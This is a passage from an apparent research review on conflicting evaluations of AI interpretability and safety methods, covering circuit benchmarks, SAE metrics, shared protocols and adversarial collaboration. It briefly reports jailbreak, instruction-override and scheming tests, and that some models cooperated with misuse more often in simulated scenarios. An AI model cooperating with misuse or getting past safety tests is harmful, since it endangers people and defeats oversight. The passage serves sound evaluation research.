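Later work still has this problem. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, compares six search methods on the same GPT-2 task. Patching measures how much of the behaviour the circuit's activations can restore, and ablation measures how much of it remains when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. The last column gives the share of the circuit's known attention heads (parts of the model that move information between tokens) that each method found.

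| Search method | Patching | Ablation | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 13% |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 33% |
| CDT | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0% |

CDT scored perfectly on ablation but found none of the known heads, while EAP-GP found the most known heads but came fifth on ablation. These figures come from one seed and one small model. ACDC did badly on every measure, so the choice of metric affects some of these comparisons much more than others.

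*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, from October 2026, measures how often the worse of two circuits scores higher on faithfulness. On most tasks, the better circuit is the one that matches the full model's answers more often on new prompts. On a task about comparing years, it is the one that more often gives an end year later than the starting year. The researchers compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods, and the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method. In a separate test on circuits they had edited themselves, the figure for the years task was 4.4 percent when they replaced activations outside the circuit with ones from other prompts, but 53.4 percent when they replaced them with zeros. In the pairs where the worse circuit scored higher with zeros, it gave a later year 25.5 percentage points less often than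 the better circuit, on average.

Some of this conflict comes from comparing probabilities with answers. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51 percent and "John" 49 percent. A circuit that reverses these figures has nearly the same probabilities but gives the wrong answer, while one that gives "Mary" 90 percent has the right answer but very different probabilities. The researchers also measured answers while replacing activations outside the circuit with ones from other prompts, so their standard for a better circuit depends on the kind of replacement they chose. That may partly explain why faithfulness agreed with their standard more often when it was measured with the same kind of replacement. But they also restored some of the original activations in 100 selected cases where the ranking was wrong, and this corrected the ranking in 96 of them. The replacement therefore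 seems to have caused at least some of the errors.

### When does averaging several metrics hide a disagreement?

Karvonen and colleagues argue that methods need several metrics because they have several uses, and warn that any single score for SAEs would depend on arbitrary weights. Using several metrics makes sense when each matches a real use. Someone who wants to run a model on rebuilt activations should probably choose BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that led on reconstruction with few active features, while someone who wants one feature per concept may do better with Matryoshka. Circuits also need several metrics, because the whole model is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself but explains nothing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore measures a circuit's faithfulness, its size, and whether the model fails without it.

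But some metrics are faulty whatever they are used for. No plausible use justifies scoring a perfect SAE below 11 imperfect ones, or comparing a method given 392 attempts with one given a single attempt. Researchers can find such faults by testing a metric on cases where they already know the answer, as Chanin did, before they treat its disagreement with other metrics as a trade-off.

Averaging works well when the scores all measure the same quantity and differ mainly through noise. The more reliable version of sparse probing, for example, averages over 113 datasets instead of five. Averaging works badly when the scores measure different things, because the winner then depends on the weights. Chanin found that the metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 on four very different SAEs but only 0.08 on four similar ones. Developers usually have to choose between similar SAEs, where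 knowing the winner on one metric gives almost no information about the winner on another.

Averaging metrics can also give the noisiest one the most influence. When Chanin measured one SAE repeatedly with different seeds, the standard deviation was 0.002 for the better version of sparse probing and 0.022 for spurious correlation removal with 500 features deleted. Suppose SAE A is truly better than SAE B by 0.02 on probing and equal on the other metric. With one run each, B would still have the higher average about a quarter of the time, although A would almost always score higher on probing alone. Putting both metrics on a common scale would not fix this if most of the variation in one of them is noise.

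## What can shared protocols fix?

In most of the disputes so far, each group chose its own models, settings and metrics. With a shared protocol, several groups agree on these choices before testing any methods, so a difference in their results has fewer possible causes. Interpretability researchers have built such a protocol for comparing methods of finding circuits, and researchers outside safety have built a stricter one for comparing training algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried a looser approach, testing each other's models.

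### What a protocol has to settle

A protocol can fix a condition, so that every group uses the same value, or vary it on purpose, so that every group covers the same range. Fixing takes less compute, but the verdict then applies only to the fixed value. If $\Delta(c)$ is method A's lead over method B under conditions $c$, groups that test an agreed set of conditions $C$ can report both the average lead and the share of conditions in which A is ahead:

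$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \Delta(c), \qquad q = \frac{|\{c \in C : \Delta(c) > 0\}|}{|C|}$$

Suppose method A leads by 1 point on nine base models and trails by 12 points on a tenth. It wins on 90 percent of the models but trails by 0.3 points on average. A paper that reported only one of these figures would mislead some readers.

| Element | What the protocol should do | Conflict it removes |
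|---|---|---|
| Base models | Vary them across families and sizes chosen in advance | Groups draw general conclusions from different models |
| Layers | Fix a rule for choosing the layer, and apply it to each method separately | The chosen layer happens to suit one method |
| Data splits | Fix them, and keep one test set hidden | Groups use different data, or choose settings on the test data |
| Baselines | Fix a minimum list, with settings from people who know each method | A new method beats a neglected rival |
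| Search budget | Fix the number of tries or hours, and count all tuning | The larger search wins |
| Metrics | Use one for each intended use, after checking it on cases with known answers | Groups measure different things, or use a faulty score |
| Seeds | Vary them, and fix how many runs each method gets | Chance decides a close result |
| Reporting | Require every setting, score and exclusion | Readers can't tell why two results differ |

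A rule for choosing layers is better than a fixed layer number because the same number can mean different relative depths in different models. Good reporting lets readers trace a disagreement between two results to its cause, even though it doesn't make the results agree.

A shared protocol cannot settle how good a method has to be, and that question was part of the disagreement between Google DeepMind and Anthropic over SAE probes.

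### A shared test for interpretability methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) because researchers usually compared new methods with old ones in tests they designed themselves. The benchmark specifies four base models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, and tasks such as arithmetic, science questions and completing a sentence with the right name. It uses a model for a task only if the model gets at least 75 percent of the answers right, since a circuit for a task the model can't do would explain little.

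Entrants develop their methods on public data and upload the results, which the organisers score on a private test set. For the name task, that set contains names and objects missing from the public data. MIB also fixes what replaces the activations outside a circuit, using activations from a matching prompt with a different right answer. Earlier circuit scores were hard to compare because this choice was not fixed.

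The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a full model $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer over the matching prompt's answer, and $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit. Entrants supply circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model, and the organisers plot $f$ against size. The two metrics are CPR, the area under this curve (higher is better), and CMD, the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better).

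A set of circuits that favors the right answer 1.5 times as strongly as the full model at every circuit size has a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. A set that matches the model exactly has a CPR of 1.0 and a CMD of 0, which is worse on CPR but better on CMD. CPR suits someone looking for the parts that help a model do a task, while CMD suits someone who wants to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

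In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB, and four teams entered ten methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. (Arad and Belinkov had also written one of the replies to AxBench.) The table shows some circuit-track results, for the name task on two models.

| Method | How it works | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
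|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | Existing method that estimates each connection's effect | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid ensemble | Averages the scores of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Edge filtering | Drops connections whose effect changes sign between samples | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| IPE | Scores whole paths from input to output | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |
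| Random | Picks connections at random | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |

IPE tied for the best CMD on GPT-2 but did little better than chance on Qwen. If its inventors had tested it only on GPT-2 and another group had tested it only on Qwen, they would have published opposite conclusions. MIB reports both results side by side, so readers can see that the base model matters. Across the competition, edge filtering did especially well on CMD and the hybrid ensemble did best on CPR. The organisers conclude that no method was a clear winner. The leading CMD scores often differ by only 0.01, which is too little to rank methods without knowing how much the scores vary between runs.

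The competition did not standardise every condition. In the CPR results, the hybrid ensemble covered only three of the 11 combinations of model and task, while edge filtering covered nine. The organisers did not compare compute, so a method could have won through a larger search. Two of the organisers, Arad and Belinkov, also helped write the edge-filtering entry. Nothing suggests that this affected its scores, but the competition would be easier to trust if its organisers had not entered.

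MIB's other track tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable, such as the country a city is in. Researchers replace the part of the activations that a method identifies with the same part from another prompt, then count how often the answer changes as expected. Arad and colleagues report each method's average score over all layers and its score at its best layer, and the choice of score can reverse a ranking.

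On one multiple-choice test with Qwen, DAS, a method that learns the relevant directions from examples, averaged 86 percent across layers. Replacing the whole list of activations, a cruder method, averaged 35 percent. At each method's best layer, DAS scored 95 percent and the cruder method scored 99. The private test set for this task has only 50 questions, so the 4-point gap could be chance, but chance can't explain the loss of DAS's 51-point lead. For this task, researchers need DAS only if they have to work at an arbitrary layer and can't search for a good one.

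In the same track, one method can select either SAE features or the model's own units, so the two can be compared. Selecting the model's units did better in all 12 comparisons the competition reports when scores were averaged over layers, and in nine of them at the best layer. The choice of layer rule changes the size of the result but not its direction, so this is stronger evidence than a test at a single layer would be.

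### Making tuning part of the method

Mueller and colleagues did not tune MIB's baselines exhaustively, and MIB does not limit how much entrants tune. AlgoPerf, a competition run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has explicit rules for tuning. It compares training algorithms, such as Adam and SGD, by how quickly they reach a target score on eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. All entries run on the same hardware.

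Entrants can choose between two sets of rules. Under external tuning, they submit one range of settings for all tasks. The organisers draw five settings from it, train with each, and record the fastest time to the target. They repeat this with five seeds and take the median. Under self-tuning, the algorithm must choose its own settings in a single run per seed. Any time it spends trying settings counts as training time, but it has three times as long to reach the target.

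These rules would have prevented the problem in Li's study, where a common codebase and shared settings left SimPO badly tuned. SimPO's inventors would have submitted their recommended range for $\beta$, and every method would have had five tries. Dahl and colleagues (2023), who designed AlgoPerf, warned entrants in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* that they might have to think harder about tuning than inventors of training algorithms usually do, but hoped the effort would end a "cycle of hype and abandonment".

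The first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report that the external-tuning winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained networks about 28 percent faster than the baseline on average. The self-tuning winner, a version of Schedule Free AdamW, was about 8 percent faster than its own baseline and was the only self-tuning entry to beat it. It would have come eighth under the external-tuning rules. The best algorithm therefore depends on whether the user can run five trials in parallel, and the competition has a separate leaderboard for each case.

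AlgoPerf's scoring rewards reliability. For each entry $s$, the organisers compute the share of the $n$ tasks on which it reaches the target within $\tau$ times the fastest entry's time:

$$\rho_s(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{w : t_{s,w} \le \tau\, t^*_w\}\big|$$

Here $t_{s,w}$ is the entry's time on task $w$ and $t^*_w$ is the fastest time. The final score is the average of $\rho_s(\tau)$ as $\tau$ goes from 1 to 4. Suppose A takes 10 hours on each of four tasks, while B takes 8 hours on three of them and never finishes the fourth. B scores 0.75. A is within 1.25 times the best time on every task and scores 0.94. If the organisers had instead averaged the times and counted B's unfinished task at a 12-hour time limit, B would have won with an average of 9 hours to A's 10.

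Similarly, in the competition, an entry called CASPR Adaptive ranked third by average speed-up even though it earned a valid time on only four of the eight tasks. Distributed Shampoo won overall although it was the fastest on only two tasks.

Repeated runs mattered too. On one image task, several entries reached the target with at least one seed, but only one reached it with the three or more seeds that the median requires. Scoring each entry's best run would have credited the others with a success that users could not rely on.

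Kasimbeg and colleagues also checked how other rules would have changed the results. When they left out one task at a time, the winners stayed the same in all but one case. But a smaller set of tasks, planned as a first round that would take less compute, gave a substantially different ranking. A protocol's results can evidently hold up when one of eight tasks is removed, but a small subset may not predict the result of the full test.

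Even the shared code needed a lot of work, because entrants could use either of two programming frameworks, PyTorch and JAX. Their default settings differ in small ways, such as how they choose a network's starting weights. Without careful use of newer PyTorch features, the speed gap between the frameworks could reach 60 percent, more than twice the winner's lead over the baseline. The organisers reduced most of the gaps to 12 percent or less. Safety researchers often compare methods from separate codebases without checking for such differences.

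Scoring the whole competition took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each, or roughly 45 years on a single processor. Each external-tuning entry needed 350 training runs. To reduce the compute needed, Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend using three seeds instead of five and shorter time limits. A steering comparison would need far less compute because steering doesn't retrain the model, but a preference-training comparison on several large models could need more.

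AlgoPerf also does not test performance under distribution shift, which matters a lot for safety methods and was the main point of dispute over SAE probes. It measures how long a network takes to reach a target on validation data.

### When labs test each other's models

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. The exercise compared models rather than methods, but it had many of the same problems. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, partly because it knew its own models much better.

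One test measured whether a model keeps following a developer's instructions when a user tries to persuade it not to. The Claude models did slightly better than o3. But people had found the test's prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude. The test therefore covered known weaknesses in OpenAI's models and could have missed weaknesses in Claude. A fair protocol would give the attackers equal time with each model.

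In another test, OpenAI used 60 forbidden requests, each with about 20 disguises, and had an AI judge score the answers. Claude appeared somewhat less safe than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of this gap came from the judge's mistakes. For example, a landlord asked how to turn away tenants with disabilities without breaking the law. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and the judge marked this as a failure because it was not a plain refusal. Such mistakes affected every model but were more common with Claude. If both companies had adopted this judge as a shared standard, they would have agreed on a gap that was mostly false.

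The settings also affected the scores. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models did better with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, and so did Opus 4 on tests for scheming. A lab that tested only one setting could have overrated or underrated the models.

o3 did well in both companies' tests, but the tests gave different impressions of o4-mini. It resisted disguised requests well in OpenAI's test, but Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 all cooperated with misuse more often than o3 in Anthropic's simulated scenarios. These findings are compatible, because a model can be good at recognizing disguised requests and still be too willing to help in a long conversation. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's researchers as calling the science of alignment evaluations "new and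 far from mature".

OpenAI thought that more standardised test software would make future rounds easier, and saw a role for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Those bodies have begun running joint tests. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. An exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents, mainly to learn how to run such tests consistently rather than to rank models. It makes sense to settle the method first if the settings can change the ranking.

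### Closed models and withheld evidence

OpenAI tested Claude through a public interface, which returns text but no activations. Text is enough to test how a model behaves, but training a linear probe or steering with a sparse autoencoder requires access to activations. A shared protocol for interpretability methods must therefore use open models, unless a company runs the tests itself. Results from open models may not carry over to the larger commercial models that the methods are meant to make safer.

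Companies also withhold the material behind their behavioural tests. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) list what outsiders would need to check common safety claims, including the prompts, the judge's instructions, the scoring rules and the exact model version. Their example of relatively good practice is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which came with a public technical report and evaluations by outside institutes. But Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report, and other researchers could not reproduce the main safety results.

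Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since prompts that test whether a model will help with biological weapons could themselves help someone build one. Researchers have proposed several ways to make results easier to check.

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a standard for how developers report evaluations in the documents they publish with a model. It initially covers chemical and biological risks. Reports that follow such a standard should give readers enough detail to notice, for instance, that two labs allowed different numbers of attempts. The main objection is that a complete report can still describe a bad test. If a lab gives one attack method far more attempts than the method it is compared with, the comparison is unsound even if the lab discloses the difference.

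Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, link the strength of a published claim to the evidence that others can check. Authors would list each safety claim in a paper, describe exactly which system they tested and under what conditions, and assign the claim to one of three tiers:

| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the authors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
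| Public | Anyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not that a model is safe enough to release |

In an invented example of the controlled tier, a paper uses 2,400 secret prompts to show that a model gives little help with weapons. The panel confirms the claim within its stated limits. It also notes publicly that the AI judge disagreed with human raters on about 8 percent of a sample, and that the paper's calculation did not allow for this. Readers would learn about a possible flaw without seeing the prompts.

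The main objection is that companies could avoid the rules by publishing on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies have a reason to comply because they submit work to NeurIPS for the credibility of peer review. This is only partly convincing, since much of the most important evidence already appears in company reports that no conference reviews. The panel would also have limited capacity, taking at most five papers per conference in its first year, at an estimated 40 to 60 hours each.

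The proposal would not affect most disputes over methods either. It covers claims that a highly capable model is safe enough or that its developer has dealt with a risk adequately. A paper comparing SimPO with DPO on a small open model usually makes no such claim.

A proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues, also from 2025, is better suited to disputes over methods. They want machine learning conferences to add a refutations and critiques track for evidence that an earlier paper was wrong. A researcher who spends months checking someone else's result may have no prestigious place to publish the findings. The replies to AxBench and Chanin's audit of SAEBench show how useful such work can be.

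One objection to the track is that critics can rerun only what the original authors have released, so it would have the least effect on the most secretive labs. A more important objection here is that the word "refutation" suits errors better than disagreements about conditions. If a method does better than its alternatives at one layer and worse at another, a paper that reports the worse result narrows the original claim without refuting it. Unless reviewers insisted on that distinction, the track could produce more of the conflicting verdicts it is supposed to resolve.

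### Can everyone agree and still be wrong?

The best argument for a fixed benchmark is that results become comparable and accumulate. A small group can test one new method and compare it with the published scores of ten others. This comparison is reliable only if the rest of the test is identical, which it was not in the replies to AxBench. A private test set also prevents anyone from choosing settings by looking at the answers.

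The argument against shared benchmarks is that they also lock in choices their designers could reasonably have made differently. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark is a claim about what a field should consider important. MIB's largest model has 8 billion parameters, and its tasks have short answers that a program can check. A method for finding deception in long conversations could be valuable, but MIB would not measure that value.

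A shared protocol can also lead every group that uses it to make the same mistake. If five groups design their own tests and reach the same conclusion, the same flaw is unlikely to have misled all of them. If all five use one benchmark with a faulty metric, their agreement adds much less evidence. For example, two of SAEBench's metrics later failed an audit.

Researchers may also improve their scores without improving what the benchmark is supposed to measure, as Mueller and colleagues themselves warn. This may have happened within months, when one team in the competition on MIB added a more flexible, non-linear step to DAS. With Llama 3.1 8B, the score for finding a city's country rose from 58 to 70 percent. But a flexible enough method can learn to produce a variable that the model itself does not use, and researchers cannot tell from the score whether this has happened. Arad and colleagues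 therefore ask for further checks. A simpler, less flexible version did equally well on that test, which is mildly reassuring.

AlgoPerf's designers tried to discourage tuning to the test by adding six altered versions of the tasks after entrants had submitted their algorithms. An entry that failed an altered task lost its score on the original. Leaving the altered tasks out of the scoring would have swapped the ranks of only two entries, and Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend replacing them with one or two ordinary tasks to save work. But they can't know how many entrants would have tuned to the known tasks if no altered ones had been expected. Safety benchmarks probably need hidden tests more than AlgoPerf does, because a monitor tuned to the test may miss an attack, which is worse than the time wasted by a training algorithm tuned to the test.

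AxBench gave researchers the same concepts, judge and scoring rule, but the dispute over steering with SAEs continued because critics rejected some of those choices. A benchmark can settle such a dispute only if both sides accept the test before they see the results.

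## Could adversarial collaboration settle these disputes?

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together so that both sides accept it. Each side writes down its predictions, a neutral person helps run the study, and everyone publishes the result, whichever side it favours. Scientists have worked this way since at least the 1980s. These collaborations have rarely produced a clear winner, but they have often shown which conditions each side's claim depends on.

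### How the method works

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out a protocol for psychologists. Clark (2022), in *Why and How to Collaborate with Adversaries*, gives similar advice. Together they suggest these steps:

1. The two sides define their disagreement, and keep revising the definition until everyone accepts it.
2. They choose an arbiter, a colleague whom both sides trust.
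3. Each side names results that would change its mind at least a little, and explains in advance how it would interpret a result it did not expect. The arbiter keeps the record, so nobody can misremember it later.
4. They agree on an initial study. The arbiter collects the data, controls them and rules on disputes.
5. Each side may propose one more experiment, because people often notice flaws in a test once they dislike its result.
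6. Everyone signs a single article, with separate discussions if they still disagree. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, can only partly settle these disputes. Clark, Costello and colleagues argue in *Keep your enemies close* (2022) that open-science rules cannot stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect a favourite theory. A lab could preregister a comparison between a max-pooled SAE probe and a linear probe on the last token, follow its plan exactly, and still credit the SAE with a gain that came from reading the whole text. An opponent would have insisted on comparing the SAE probe with an attention probe, which also reads the whole text.

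### When both sides are partly right

Mellers and colleagues tested the protocol on a dispute about Linda, an imaginary woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked one group of students how many women like Linda were bank tellers and another group how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group gave higher numbers, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda matched a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought some had read "and" as including women who were only bank tellers or only feminists. Hertwig predicted that the clearer wording "and are" would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted it would not.

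Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, ran three experiments. The table shows the average estimates out of 100 women. Participants in two of the experiments also judged unrelated categories, such as high school teachers.

| Experiment | Unrelated categories | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial study | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
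| Proposed by Kahneman | Five, ranked before estimating | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the initial study and in his follow-up, and Hertwig's held in the experiment without unrelated categories. None of the three had expected those categories to matter. If each man had run only the experiment he proposed, they would have published opposite conclusions, much like two labs that steer at different layers. The two men still disagreed about the cause, but Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that people do not always rely on the stereotype.

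Joint authorship does not guarantee that a finding will replicate. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online list of replications, records a 2021 replication with mixed results. The effect appeared again in the story about Linda, though without support for Hertwig's explanation. It did not appear in the study's other story, about a man called James.

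Another of Kahneman's collaborations resolved a conflict over a metric. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data on 33,391 employed Americans. Happiness levelled off at around $100,000, but only among roughly the least happy fifth. Among the happiest, it rose faster above that income.

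The 2010 survey used yes-or-no questions about feelings on the previous day. High earners averaged 89 percent of the maximum on the positive questions, so the survey could identify unhappy people but could hardly distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had a finer scale but looked only at averages, which hid the unhappy group. DeepMind's test of SAE probes had a similar ceiling, because its linear probe already scored 0.999. Killingsworth and colleagues resolved their conflict without new data, so rival labs might do well to exchange existing results before they plan an experiment. However, a joint paper represents only its authors' views. Deaton took no part, and Killingsworth and colleagues warn readers not to assume that he agrees.

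### How often do people change their minds?

Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 researchers from 13 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results favoured the other side. Five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough.

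Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, although nine of them only in the right circumstances. Most rated the work as better than their other research. These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied to the survey. The arbiters' accounts may be more useful, because the arbiters had watched each team argue for choices that would have led to confident and contradictory results if no opponent had been present.

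The largest adversarial collaboration so far is Cogitate, which tested two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself, and its supporters place consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory ties it to information being broadcast across the brain, with a central role for the prefrontal cortex, at the front. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on predictions and on what would count as failure. Neutral teams then used three techniques to record the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. For two of the techniques, the teams refined their analysis on a third of the data and tested the predictions on the rest.

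*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports problems for both theories. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, and the teams did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. In the planned analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both, though many responded when the image appeared. Both theories also passed some tests. For example, the teams could tell from activity in either region whether a person was looking at a face or an object.

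The neutral researchers gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence. Each side could still defend its theory. One of the failed predictions depended on early visual areas, which had only 12 electrodes, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues also acknowledge that theorists could change the brain regions they propose and keep the mathematical core of a theory. Supporters of workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026).

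In September 2023, after the teams had presented early results but before the final paper came out, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their objections was that the experiments had not tested the theory's core ideas. Sam Marks objected to DeepMind's experiment for a similar reason. He argued that if even a perfect SAE might not help a probe, a failed probe is weak evidence against SAEs. The two sides have to agree on what a prediction tests before they collect data. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan further experiments on the same two theories in mice and non-human primates.

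Opinions moved even less in a study of AI risk, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people. One group gave a median 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other gave 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer. One of the best was expected to close the gap by only about 1 percentage point out of 20.

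Disputes over safety methods should be easier to settle than the one in the forecasting study, because a lab can train and test a probe within days. The people in that study disagreed about the distant future, and little evidence available by 2030 could resolve their disagreement.

### What many analysts can add

A two-sided collaboration normally produces one agreed analysis. If both sides share a mistaken assumption, neither will challenge it. Many-analyst studies address this problem by giving the same data and question to teams that work separately.

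*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds. *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably. But combining the teams' statistical maps showed substantial agreement about which brain regions were active.

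These studies measure how much a conclusion depends on reasonable choices by analysts who may have no stake in the answer. Two opponents cannot measure this by agreeing on a compromise. But the analysts all receive the same data, so they cannot correct a bad experiment, and nobody has to say what would change their mind. AI researchers could combine the approaches by having rivals design the experiment and outside teams analyse the stored activations without knowing the rivals' results.

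### An illustrative study of SAE probes

Isch and colleagues list 17 published collaborations, on subjects such as regret, memory and political prejudice. None tests an interpretability or alignment method, but they did most of their search in 2022, so the list is weak evidence about recent AI research. The 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI exercise differed from these collaborations because each company ran its own tests on the other's models. People from opposite sides of the SAE dispute can evidently work together, though. Kantamneni, from the MIT study, and Mossing, from OpenAI's, later collaborated on a different tool.

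The design below is an illustration. Its predictions are invented, although they draw on arguments that researchers have published.

The two sides would begin with the argument, before any experiment. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, offer a five-step template for disputes that experiments cannot easily settle:

1. A theory's defender and its critic identify its weak points.
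2. The critic states the strongest version of the theory, with the defender checking it.
3. The critic develops objections to that version, and the defender makes sure that they do not rest on a misunderstanding.
4. The defender answers with the ideas that the theory already has.
5. They finish when the defender admits that the theory needs revision, or when the critic admits that a new and non-obvious argument has saved it.

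Here, a sceptic would have to explain why SAE probes should cope better with distribution shift, which would show whether the benefit is supposed to come from SAEs themselves or from any classifier that uses only a few concepts. If supporters decided that SAEs could be valuable without improving probes, they would say so in writing, and nobody could later present a failed probe as a refutation of SAEs in general.

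They would then agree to test whether SAE probes classify better than the best probes on raw activations when training and test texts differ. The study would vary the following conditions.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Base models | Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Layer | Each method picks from the same five relative depths, using validation data |
| Tasks | 50 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it asks for help with fraud |
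| Training data | Synthetic English texts |
| Source shift | Human-written English texts |
| Language shift | Synthetic texts in a language absent from the probes' training data |
| Ways of reading a text | Last token, max-pooling and attention, each with SAE features and with raw activations |
| Search budget | 50 settings per classifier, including the layer and, for SAE probes, the choice of SAE |
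| Repeats | 10 fresh training samples with the chosen settings |

Validation data would come from the same sources as the training data, because a real user would not have the shifted texts. The arbiter would keep the test labels. With six classifiers, each task would need 600 fits for the search (6 × 2 base models × 50 settings) and 120 for the repeats. The whole study would need 36,000 fits, which is manageable because each one trains a small classifier on stored activations.

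*Assume a can opener* (Clark, Isch and colleagues, 2024) recommends that rival teams map the possible conditions together and mark where each expects to do better. SAE supporters expect an advantage on hard distribution shifts, so the arbiter would run a pilot on separate texts and drop any task on which a linear probe still scored above 0.95 after the shift. This would avoid the ceiling in DeepMind's test, but the result would apply only to tasks on which linear probes score 0.95 or lower.

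The main result would be the SAE lead, which is the AUROC of the best SAE probe minus that of the best raw probe, averaged over the tasks. The best probe of each type would be the one with the highest validation score. Suppose the two sides agree that 0.02 is the smallest lead that would matter in practice.

| Question | SAE supporters predict | Sceptics predict | Against the supporters | Against the sceptics |
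|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE lead under source shift | At least 0.02 | Zero or below | Whole 95% interval below 0.02 | Whole interval above zero |
| SAE lead under language shift | Zero or above | −0.02 or below | Whole interval below zero | Whole interval above −0.02 |
| Share of the SAE's lead over a last-token raw probe that disappears when the raw probe uses attention | Less than half | At least half | Whole interval above half | Whole interval below half |

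A result would count against a side only if it appeared with both base models. If the results differed between the models, the joint paper would report that the answer depends on the base model. The last question makes sense only if the SAE probe beats the last-token probe. Suppose the last-token probe scores 0.80, the SAE probe 0.86 and the raw attention probe 0.85. The SAE probe leads the last-token probe by 0.06 but the raw attention probe by only 0.01, so five-sixths of its lead over the last-token probe came from reading the whole text.

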